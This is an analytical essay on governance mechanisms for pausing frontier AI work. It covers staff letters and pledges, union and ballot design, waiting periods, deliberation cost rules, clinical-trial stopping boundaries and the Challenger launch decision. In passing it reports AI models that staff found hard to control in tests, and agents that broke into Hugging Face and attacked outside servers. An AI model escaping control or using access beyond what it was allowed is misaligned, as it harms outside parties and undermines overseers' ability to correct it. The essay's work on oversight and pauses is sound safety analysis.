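The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who goes by viemccoy signed but added, "I'm not in favor of stopping". thezvi praises the wording for letting people sign without agreeing on whether the time to slow down had come. This wording helped the organisers collect names, but a company could not use the signatures to decide whether to slow down, since Gao and viemccoy would presumably vote on opposite sides.

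The letter also didn't give anyone a way to vote no. An Anthropic employee who didn't sign may have opposed the request, never seen it, or not wanted to put their name to it. The 9.8% figure is therefore compatible with almost any level of support for a pause among Anthropic's staff.

Signing was also unusually safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Anthropic's high share could mean that its staff are more worried than OpenAI's, or that they were following their chief executive. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a DeepMind employee says Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to their founder and mission. This is gossip from a rival company, but it is a reason to want secret votes.

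### Doubts about the unreleased models

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that staff had found difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

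Compared with the letter, this is stronger evidence that staff and executives disagree about decisions the companies face now. But LinkedIn listed about 16,000 people at the two companies in July, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. The sources could describe their colleagues' views but couldn't count how many people held them, as a ballot could.

A ballot would need careful wording, because staff have been debating at least three policies: releasing the models, keeping them for internal use, and not training new ones. Suppose 40% of voters prefer release, 35% prefer internal use only and 25% want training to stop. Release would come first in a three-way vote, although 60% of voters oppose it. The company should ask a separate yes-or-no question about each activity.

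Asking staff only about release would also be misleading, because some people who voted no would want nobody to use the model, while others would be happy with staff using it internally. The difference matters because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### A pledge to stop if enough others do

Staff could also act without their company's permission. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading AI company made the same promise. The author leaves both numbers open and would first survey researchers to see whether they would accept any version.

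A pledger could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The condition means nobody has to stop alone, and no company loses its researchers while its rivals keep theirs.

The trigger is very demanding, though. The author lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The companies' actual chances would differ, and the least willing workforce would decide the outcome. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from "Pacing the Frontier", a much milder commitment.

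Leaving out a reluctant company would make the trigger easier to meet but would let that company carry on during the pause. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the companies they trusted least, including xAI, were two to five months behind the leaders. On that estimate, a year-long pause would need xAI's researchers to take part.

A head count is also a crude measure of whether the work would stop. By the LinkedIn figures, 100 pledgers would be 1.8% of Anthropic's staff and just under 1% of OpenAI's. Their absence might delay a model for months if they included the people who run the largest training jobs, but it might make little difference if they all came from other teams.

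Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they work, but the website would keep the names secret until every company reached *N*. Until then it would publish only a running total for each company, under a code letter. The author admits there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A single breach could also expose everyone who had pledged, before enough others had joined to protect them.

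Secrecy would end once the trigger was met, just when employers had the strongest reason to retaliate. With *N* at 100, at least 700 people would stop work together, and a company might hesitate to dismiss 100 of its researchers at once. Still, some could lose their jobs for walking out, and others could not afford months without pay.

Researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The most obvious sponsors would be other AI companies, which might not want to hire someone who had just walked out. One estimate is that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China may face more government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job.

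### The union vote at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have come closer to collective power than staff at any other leading AI company. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would give the union the right to negotiate for their colleagues. Only union members voted, but Nolan reported that recognition would cover around 1,000 staff.

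The campaign began over military contracts rather than dangerous training runs. The members wanted Google to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

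Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Muvija M (2026) reported for Reuters that the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend that period. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the body that can order a British employer to recognise a union.

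After a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed in November to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). By December 1, DeepMind's London staff were expecting a ballot soon. According to Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, the ballot will cover 1,200 people, and a majority of those who vote will decide. The organisers hope more than half will vote. If exactly half do, 301 votes, about a quarter of the staff, will be enough to win.

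Even with a union, staff might have no say over a pause. According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that a union may bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. If that view prevails, staff could not bargain over whether to train a model.

The right to refuse work would not let a single employee stop a training run either. If one engineer refuses, the company can give the job to someone else. The run stops only if enough people with the right skills refuse together, which is a strike. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who supported the union, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but none has yet faced one.

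### When a pause drives people to rivals

Staff can also defeat a pause by leaving. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause would do the most harm to the people who train frontier models. Many of them have high status and long-standing connections, so they could turn colleagues against the decision, perhaps causing a backlash like the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023. They could also take their skills and inside knowledge to a company that had not paused. A company that expected this would be reluctant to pause, and pausing might speed up its rivals.

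The author admits to knowing almost nothing about how AI companies run themselves. The pauses of 2026 are also a weak test of the argument, because they were partial and most lasted only weeks. An engineer who expects to be back at work next month has little reason to resign, but would have more reason in a pause of a year or longer.

Most proposed remedies involve planning. The company could warn staff when a pause becomes likely, for instance by running an internal market where employees bet on whether one will happen within a year. This would give people time to prepare, though some might use it to look for another job. A commenter suggests assigning everyone a "pause role" in advance, a project they would join if their usual work stopped.

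The commenter who suggests pause roles doubts that a large company could easily move much of its staff to new work within weeks. Another commenter replies that software companies reorganise like this all the time, and that the people who keep servers running or clean data would hardly notice. In this second commenter's view, only a fairly small number of researchers would need new work, and many of them probably have safety projects they would like to try.

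Unhappy staff could instead take paid leave, for several years if necessary, to keep them from joining rivals. A sceptical commenter objects that the company would be spending its money while losing its lead. The leave would also help only for a while, because new people would gain the same skills and AI might do more of the research itself. Agreements between companies to pause together would deal with the problem more directly, because staff who left would have fewer places to go.

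A company that refuses to pause can also lose staff. Liguori resigned over the lack of human oversight in DeepMind's military contracts. Such resignations change who is left to vote. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees oppose a project, and 100 of them resign over it. The opponents' share of the staff falls from 30% to 22%, so a later ballot would make the company look more united even though nobody had changed their mind.

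### Shares and pay

Many voters would own shares in the company, so a pause could cost them money. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $4 million and expects a long pause to reduce their value by 10%, or $400,000. On a panel of nine, where one vote might decide the outcome about one time in seven, voting to pause would cost the engineer about $57,000 on average.

The motive is much weaker in a large ballot. If *n* other people are each equally likely to vote either way, the chance that they split evenly is roughly √(2/(π*n*)). With 5,000 others, that is about 1 in 89, so the engineer's average loss falls to about $4,500. But the reward for studying the evidence shrinks in the same way, because a well-informed vote is no more likely to decide the result than a careless one.

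This calculation probably understates the problem, because people whose savings depend on a release may sincerely come to believe the model is safe, however little their own vote matters. Safety researchers have interests too, since a pause would probably bring them more staff, computing power and attention.

Two commenters on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggest paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and buying back the shares they already hold. That would be expensive for a whole company. For a small panel, the company could exclude the largest shareholders and promise to compensate the other members for their losses. Covering 25 people who each stood to lose $400,000 would cost at most $10 million.

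### Four possible electorates

The choice of electorate determines how much the voters know, how independently they judge, and how easily someone could put pressure on them.

| Electorate | Knowledge | Independence | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Mostly low, and hard to improve without spreading secrets | Varied jobs, but most would rely on the same few accounts of the evidence | Low for each person in a secret ballot |
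| Technical staff | High near the training run, patchy elsewhere | Many helped build the model or need its results | Managers and teammates want the run finished |
| Safety staff | Highest on test results and their limits | Shared methods, and a job they often chose because they were worried | A small group whose budget and jobs depend on management |
| Random panel | Low at first, better after a briefing | Good, if the draw leaves out the project's own team | Managers could lean on a few members, unless their names stay secret |

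If voters are chosen for their knowledge, safety staff are the natural choice, but management can change who is on the safety team whenever it likes. A chief executive who expects to lose a vote of the team could move people out of it or appoint new members who are less worried. A vote of the technical staff would be harder to manipulate because there are more of them, but a pause would disrupt their work the most.

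A random panel is the least familiar option and probably the best for a decision that can wait a week. The company can show 25 people restricted evidence that it could not safely show to 5,000. People can't lobby the members beforehand if they don't know who will serve. But chance would sometimes produce an unrepresentative panel. If 60% of the staff would favour a stop after hearing the evidence, a majority of a 25-person panel would agree about 85% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel about 98%.

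The company could draw the panel from technical staff outside the project, who could follow the evidence but had not built the model. Safety staff could present the case for stopping, and the project's leaders the case for continuing. Experts would then influence the decision by persuading the voters, so the company would not have to decide how much extra weight to give experts' votes. All the members would still work for the same chief executive and hear the same evidence, so the panel could not replace an independent board.

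### Keeping a ballot secret

A secret ballot protects voters from their managers and from their colleagues, who may have spent months on the training run. Worried employees may have good reason to want that protection. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's research contracts barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions of the company, a restriction Liguori could not find at any other leading AI company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force a reversal, and DeepMind now plans to amend the contracts retroactively.

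Published results can reveal how people voted even when names are hidden. If a team of six votes unanimously to stop and the company publishes results by team, everyone knows how each member voted. Running totals, which the conditional pledge would use, can also expose people. If the total rises by one an hour after a researcher complains in a meeting, colleagues will suspect that researcher. A company should publish only one total, after voting has closed, and have an outside body count the votes so that managers never see the records.

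The result will probably leak. Lovely had OpenAI's internal messages, and Mills had more than two dozen sources. A headline that 40% of a company's staff wanted to stop a release would alarm customers and investors. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, so employees who knew the result early could profit by trading on it. It would be safer to assume the result will come out, and to give it to the board and the public at the same time.

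### Whether an advisory vote is worth holding

An advisory vote would show the board how many staff want to stop and how many do not, which open letters and leaks cannot do. It would include staff who would never sign a letter or talk to a reporter. The board could still decide against the majority.

The main danger of a staff vote is that executives would use a large majority to dismiss a specialist. If 90% of staff voted to continue, a chief executive could cite that figure against the one engineer who had found a serious flaw. Ignoring the vote could also do harm. If a large majority voted to stop and the company continued without an explanation, those staff would have good reason to resign.

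Both problems are smaller if the vote can only raise an alarm. At least 200 Anthropic employees already receive the company's full Risk Report, so they have seen much of the evidence and could serve as the voters. Anthropic could ask them, in a secret ballot, whether any activity covered by the report should stop. If at least 40 said yes, the board would have to meet and give a written answer. If fewer did, the ordinary procedure would continue, and nobody could cite the result as approval.

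Organising even this ballot would take days, so it would suit the weeks before a release or a large training run, when staff have time to read the report.

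## Waiting periods and the cost of slow decisions

A vote takes days, and a thorough safety review can take a month. A company can let the work continue while it decides, as OpenAI did from May to July 2026 while its staff tried to understand what its agents were doing. It can stop the work until it decides, as OpenAI did with its riskiest research runs after the July incident. Or it can set a waiting period before the next step, as Anthropic did in November.

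### Whether to stop while deliberating

Suppose a panel receives a worrying report about a model that staff are using inside the company, and expects to need several days to decide what to do. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *h* the chance per day that a dangerous model does serious harm, and *L* the size of that harm in money. If the model keeps running, the expected loss is *p* × *h* × *L* a day. If it stops, the company loses *c* a day in idle computers and late products. The company should therefore stop the model while it deliberates if

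*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

For example, suppose the chance of danger is 10%, the daily chance of harm if the danger is real (*h*) is 1%, and the harm (*L*) would be $50 billion. The expected loss from continuing is then $50 million a day. If stopping costs $20 million a day (*c*), the company should stop. The break-even chance of danger is *c*/(*h* × *L*), which is 4% here.

The length of the deliberation multiplies both sides of the rule, so it cancels out. "We only need a few days" is therefore a poor argument for leaving a model running. A longer deliberation does raise the stakes. Stopping work for thirty days would cost $600 million, while leaving the model running for that time would carry an expected loss of about $1.3 billion. Over eight weeks, roughly the time OpenAI's staff took to understand the significance of what they had seen, a 1% daily chance of harm becomes a 43% chance.

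Stopping also lowers the cost of each extra day of deliberation from $50 million to $20 million. But the panel should apply the rule again whenever it learns something new. One vote to continue from a member of the nine-person panel described earlier would lower the chance of danger from 10% to 4%, the break-even point. If the panel had started at 2% and left the model running, one vote to stop would raise the chance to almost 7%, which is above the break-even point, so the panel should stop the model.

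### What the rule leaves out

Stopping and restarting may have a fixed cost, however short the stop. If that cost is $10 million in the example, where stopping saves $30 million a day, stopping is worthwhile only if deliberation takes more than eight hours. This is one possible defence of OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which lets work continue during a short investigation. The defence fails if an agent is already attacking somebody's server, because the daily chance of harm is then far above 1%.

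The rule also depends on whose losses the company counts. The company pays for idle computers itself, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the company counts only the harm it expects to pay for, a tenth of the total, the break-even chance of danger rises from 4% to 40%. An executive could then follow the rule and still leave a model running that people outside the company would want stopped.

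Some harm is irreversible, and a dollar figure describes it badly. A company can restart a paused model, but it cannot retrieve one that thieves have copied or undo deaths that a model has caused. A panel that cannot agree on a figure for the harm could work backwards from its decision. If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing the harm each day, and pausing costs $20 million a day, then anyone who wants to continue is treating the harm as smaller than $20 billion. The panel can then ask whether they believe that.

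Stopping may not remove all of the danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that merely storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. When the company estimates the risk of each day's delay, it should therefore count only the part that stopping would remove.

The loss of a lead is the hardest harm of a pause to measure. A one-day stop wastes little more than a day of computing time, but a six-month stop could lose the company its customers and its position ahead of less careful rivals. The daily harm grows as the deliberation goes on, so a stop that was right in the first week may be wrong in the tenth. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months of research. This is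 less reassuring for a single company, because its American rivals also have enormous amounts of computing power.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down but not stop, and announced two delays at Anthropic. One was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining (the initial stage of training) for the company's next model. The two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage giving these reasons in full. No incident had prompted the decision.

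The January date is a minimum. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day it announced the pause. One day's price is weak evidence, because other news affects it too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise does not support the fear that any delay would frighten shareholders away.

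The delay may also have been only a small sacrifice for Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. If Anthropic disclosed how it used the computers during those six weeks, that would be better evidence than either guess.

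The other delay is a fixed 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei described the wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

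Amodei also wants Congress to impose a much longer wait on every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to making the longer wait depend on what rivals do, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

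### What a wait achieves if nobody has to decide anything

The 14-day wait prevents a new model from starting to improve its successor on the day it is finished, even though nobody at Anthropic has to hold a vote during that time. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons. Because a fixed wait requires no proof of danger, nobody can avoid it by claiming that a particular model looks fine. It also removes one reason to hurry the safety testers, since finishing early would not let the research start sooner.

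Two weeks may not be long enough for the tests, however. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods, while two weeks contain only ten. The same survey found that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent about three of them on active evaluation. Anthropic can begin testing before training ends, but only on an earlier version of the model.

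The critics mainly complain that the wait is too short. Häggström assumes that Anthropic is six model generations away from an AI it could no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days.

Progress would not stop, though, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tries to account for this with a mathematical model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own estimates. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive. The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock.

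| Length of wait | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland also warns that the uncertainty is high. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, but they still fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier hoped slowing down might provide.

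The six-week pretraining delay does even worse in this modelling. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher, because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better training methods during the six weeks and use them all in January. The delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment rather than to hold back progress, so it may still be worthwhile if they have improved by January.

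Lifland supports the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. In an earlier post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo preferred to combine waits with a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. The cap would slow research immediately, while the wait would have more effect in the long run.

A waiting period also restricts only the activities it names. Anthropic's commitment covers research on more capable models, so staff could use a new model for other internal work on the first day. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the kind of wait that companies find easiest, which is to delay public release while development and internal use continue.

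annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a broader wait. The developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue, partly because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. This design would cover more of the danger inside a company than Anthropic's does. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so safety testing needs a secure sandbox even while everything else waits.

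Outsiders also need a way to check that the company is waiting. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that verifying a ban on internal use requires monitoring how the company uses its computers, because the company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored machines.

### How clinical trials decide to stop early

Anthropic's wait ends on a fixed date whatever the tests find. Medical researchers have more experience of using results to decide when to end a trial. If a new drug is much better than the old one, continuing the trial deprives half the patients of it, and if the new drug is harmful, continuing exposes the other half to it. But a committee that stops the trial too soon may mistake a chance result for a real effect.

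Large trials therefore often appoint an independent data monitoring committee, which examines the results at scheduled points and advises whether to stop. The people running the trial usually do not see these results. The committee calculates a number called *z*, which is the observed difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. If the drug has no effect and the committee looks only once, there is a 5% chance that *z* will be above 1.96 or below −1.96, and researchers conventionally accept that risk.

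If the committee looks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time *z* passes 1.96 in either direction, the chance of a false stop rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, because random variation can push *z* past 1.96 at any of them.

A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used one in 1979. For five looks, it requires the absolute value of *z* to reach 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look *k*.

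| Look | Share of the data collected | *z* needed to stop | Chance of reaching it by luck at this look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false stop over all five looks is 5%, the same as for a single look at 1.96. The chances in the last column add up to more than 5% because a trial whose *z* is large by chance at one look often has a large *z* at the next. If *z* is 2.5 at the second look, the trial continues, although a committee using 1.96 each time would have stopped it.

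AI companies check their models far more often than five times. If monitoring software wrongly flags a safe run on 1% of days, and its errors are independent from day to day, a 100-day run has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The company can tolerate false alarms, like engineers' mistaken halts, only if each stoppage is short.

Repeated testing is more dangerous when the company is deciding whether to restart. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If engineers make a minor change and retest after each failure, up to five tests in all, the model has a 41% chance of passing. A company that retests until the model passes will miss many dangers, even if each test is sound. It should set the number of attempts beforehand or require a better result on each later attempt.

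Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a related lesson from medicine, where researchers register in advance what will count as success so that they don't change the standard to fit the result.

An AI company should copy the advance commitment and independent committee used in clinical trials, but not necessarily the stopping boundary. O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes stopping hardest at the start, which suits a trial because stopping usually ends it for good. A halt to an AI run is easy to reverse, and the first days may be the most dangerous, so the rule fits decisions to restart better than decisions to halt. A company could demand overwhelming evidence of safety to restart a model after one day, and less after a full review. Trial committees also commonly accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than because of benefit, and an AI company should do the same.

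### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

A stopping rule is little use if the next model is ready before anyone has finished examining the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two numbers for each new generation. The first, the time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, the time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team decided in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

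They chose "time to check" over "time to understand" because a review can end, while understanding may never be complete. They also set no maximum ratio between the numbers, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. They are concerned about review debt, which builds up when a company trains or releases a new model before it has dealt with important findings about the previous one.

Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and its only review team needs 80 days for each. The first review ends 80 days after the first model is ready, but the sixth review ends 180 days after the sixth model is ready, on the day the company finishes its ninth. Any warning in the sixth review comes too late to affect the seventh, eighth and ninth models. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end 20 days after the next model was ready.

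The numbers alone would not delay anything, so Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to publish a rule for what it must complete before the next major step, such as particular tests or a review of serious incidents. In the example with two teams, if no model could enter use until the review of the previous one was complete, each new model would be delayed by at least 20 days. A company could add a fixed minimum wait to this rule, so that nobody gains by declaring a review complete after three days.

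Companies would have a motive to manipulate both numbers. They could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it ends on time and leaves out the awkward questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor run the clocks, record each stage of building separately and keep the original timestamps. Until a supervisor exists, a company could publish the numbers along with its own definitions, and outsiders would at least notice if the definitions changed.

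No company is known to publish both its time to build and its time to check, but the time to build is probably shrinking. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI is helping with the work. If checking has not sped up as much, review debt is growing.

### When a deadline turns into approval

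Many regulators work under deadlines that favour the applicant. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The Federal Communications Commission plans to propose a milder rule for telecommunications permits, according to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*. The commission would presume that a state or city had effectively prohibited the service if it did not act on an application within 120 days. The applicant would not get its permit automatically, but the state or city would start any dispute at a disadvantage.

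Such rules make sense when needless delay is the main worry. They are a poor fit for a dangerous model, because the model goes ahead whether a reviewer approves it or is too overworked to open the file. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar weakness. As worded, the commitment covers only the first 14 days, so something else would have to hold the model back if the tests found a problem or were still unfinished.

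The simplest fix is to continue the wait until a named reviewer signs to confirm that the tests are complete and found nothing that should hold the model back. The company would also need deputies so that the reviewer's illness or holiday doesn't delay the work. Deadlines are still useful for making people respond, provided that a missed deadline passes the question to someone more senior. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar process for an outside supervisor's concerns, which would go to a named executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

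### Delay as a tactic

People can also delay a decision deliberately, and who benefits depends on whether training continues by default during the review. If a training run has ten days left and continues during the review, a manager who wants it finished can ask for a two-week review. The request will sound responsible, and the run will be over before anyone votes. If the run is stopped during the review, someone who opposes the whole project can keep asking for one more test without having to win the argument against the project.

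Stopping work during deliberation defeats the manager but helps the opponent. To limit the opponent's advantage, a company could require anyone who asks for more time to name the test they want, the date it will finish and the result that would change their vote. If no result would change it, the test wouldn't help the decision. In the earlier example, a five-day test costs $100 million in stopped work, so the panel is entitled to ask for these details. It should still grant the time if the answer is convincing, because $100 million is small compared with a harm of $50 billion.

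### Emergency exceptions

Any fixed waiting period will sometimes be harmful. A company might find one of its models attacking outside systems while a newly trained model that could help stop it is still in its waiting period. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could release one named version early to respond to one specific incident. The body that sets the waiting period would then have to confirm or revoke the exception within a set number of days.

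Without limits like these, exceptions tend to spread. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions in a contract giving outside evaluators access to a company could grow until they cover the parts that matter. The same could happen to a waiting period if "emergency" came to include a rival's new release or a large customer's deadline. Suppose a company trains 20 models a year and exempts five of them from a 14-day wait. The five would probably be the models it was most impatient to use, which are likely to be the most capable. Yet the average wait would fall only to 10.5 days, which looks harmless in an annual report.

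Publishing each exception with its reason would make this pattern visible. The company could also apply the rest of the waiting period to the exempted model once the emergency was over, so that declaring an emergency would never save time on ordinary research.

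## How group discussion can suppress a warning

Time to deliberate helps only if people raise the evidence of danger and weigh it fairly. Thirty-four engineers and managers held a conference call on the evening of January 27, 1986, about the fault that would destroy the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. They talked for more than two hours, but the launch went ahead.

### The night before the launch

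Challenger's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to block the hot gas. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the call in its 1986 report.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. That flight had also had the worst leak of hot gas past a seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning and objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not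 launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. About ten engineers and four managers were in the room in Utah. The most senior manager, Jerald Mason, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showed photographs of soot from earlier flights, but both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He then polled Lund, Kilminster and the fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, and all four favoured launching.

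Kilminster went back on the line and read the new recommendation. NASA manager Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

### Three faults in the procedure

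The first fault was that only managers voted. "We only polled the management people," Mason told the Presidential Commission, because it was already clear that the group would not be unanimous. Disagreement is a reason to poll everyone, but Mason judged the quieter engineers' views from their manner and thought that two of them supported the launch. Boisjoly did not remember any engineer saying anything in favour of it.

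The burden of proof had also shifted. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the change until days later. Nobody could have proved this. As the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out, five of the six joints held on the day, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show only that failure had become more likely. If each of six joints has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, there is a 26% chance that at least one will fail.

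Finally, Lund had to vote aloud in front of Mason, the superior who had just told him to put on his management hat. He could not have voted no without openly defying Mason. This may not have changed his vote. Both men remembered a calm discussion of engineering facts, and Lund said the temperature data were inconclusive because one of the warmest flights had leaked too.

Reinartz's question at the end was a poor substitute for a poll, since he put it to everyone at once, after Thiokol had announced its position. Boisjoly kept quiet because he had already given his view and believed that managers were entitled to decide. In the "go" or "no-go" poll before a launch, by contrast, every controller has to answer.

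### Vaughan's rival explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a case of managers breaking rules to meet a schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how 122,000 pages of NASA documents led her to believe that they had followed the rules.

O-rings had been coming back damaged for years before the Challenger launch. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a possible sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for accepting slightly more damage. Managers and engineers did this together, and some of those who opposed the launch had written the earlier risk assessments. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

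Vaughan also found that the Commission had misread some of the evidence. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on flying with the O-ring problem before each of the six previous launches. The Commission took this to mean he had ignored the restriction, but at NASA a waiver was a signed exception that followed an extra review. Information was lost as the reviews moved up to senior levels. Engineers argued for a day at the lowest level, and by the top level their case had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

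The two accounts overlap, since the Presidential Commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk. They differ mainly over whether the managers that night knowingly took a chance or sincerely applied a standard that had gradually loosened.

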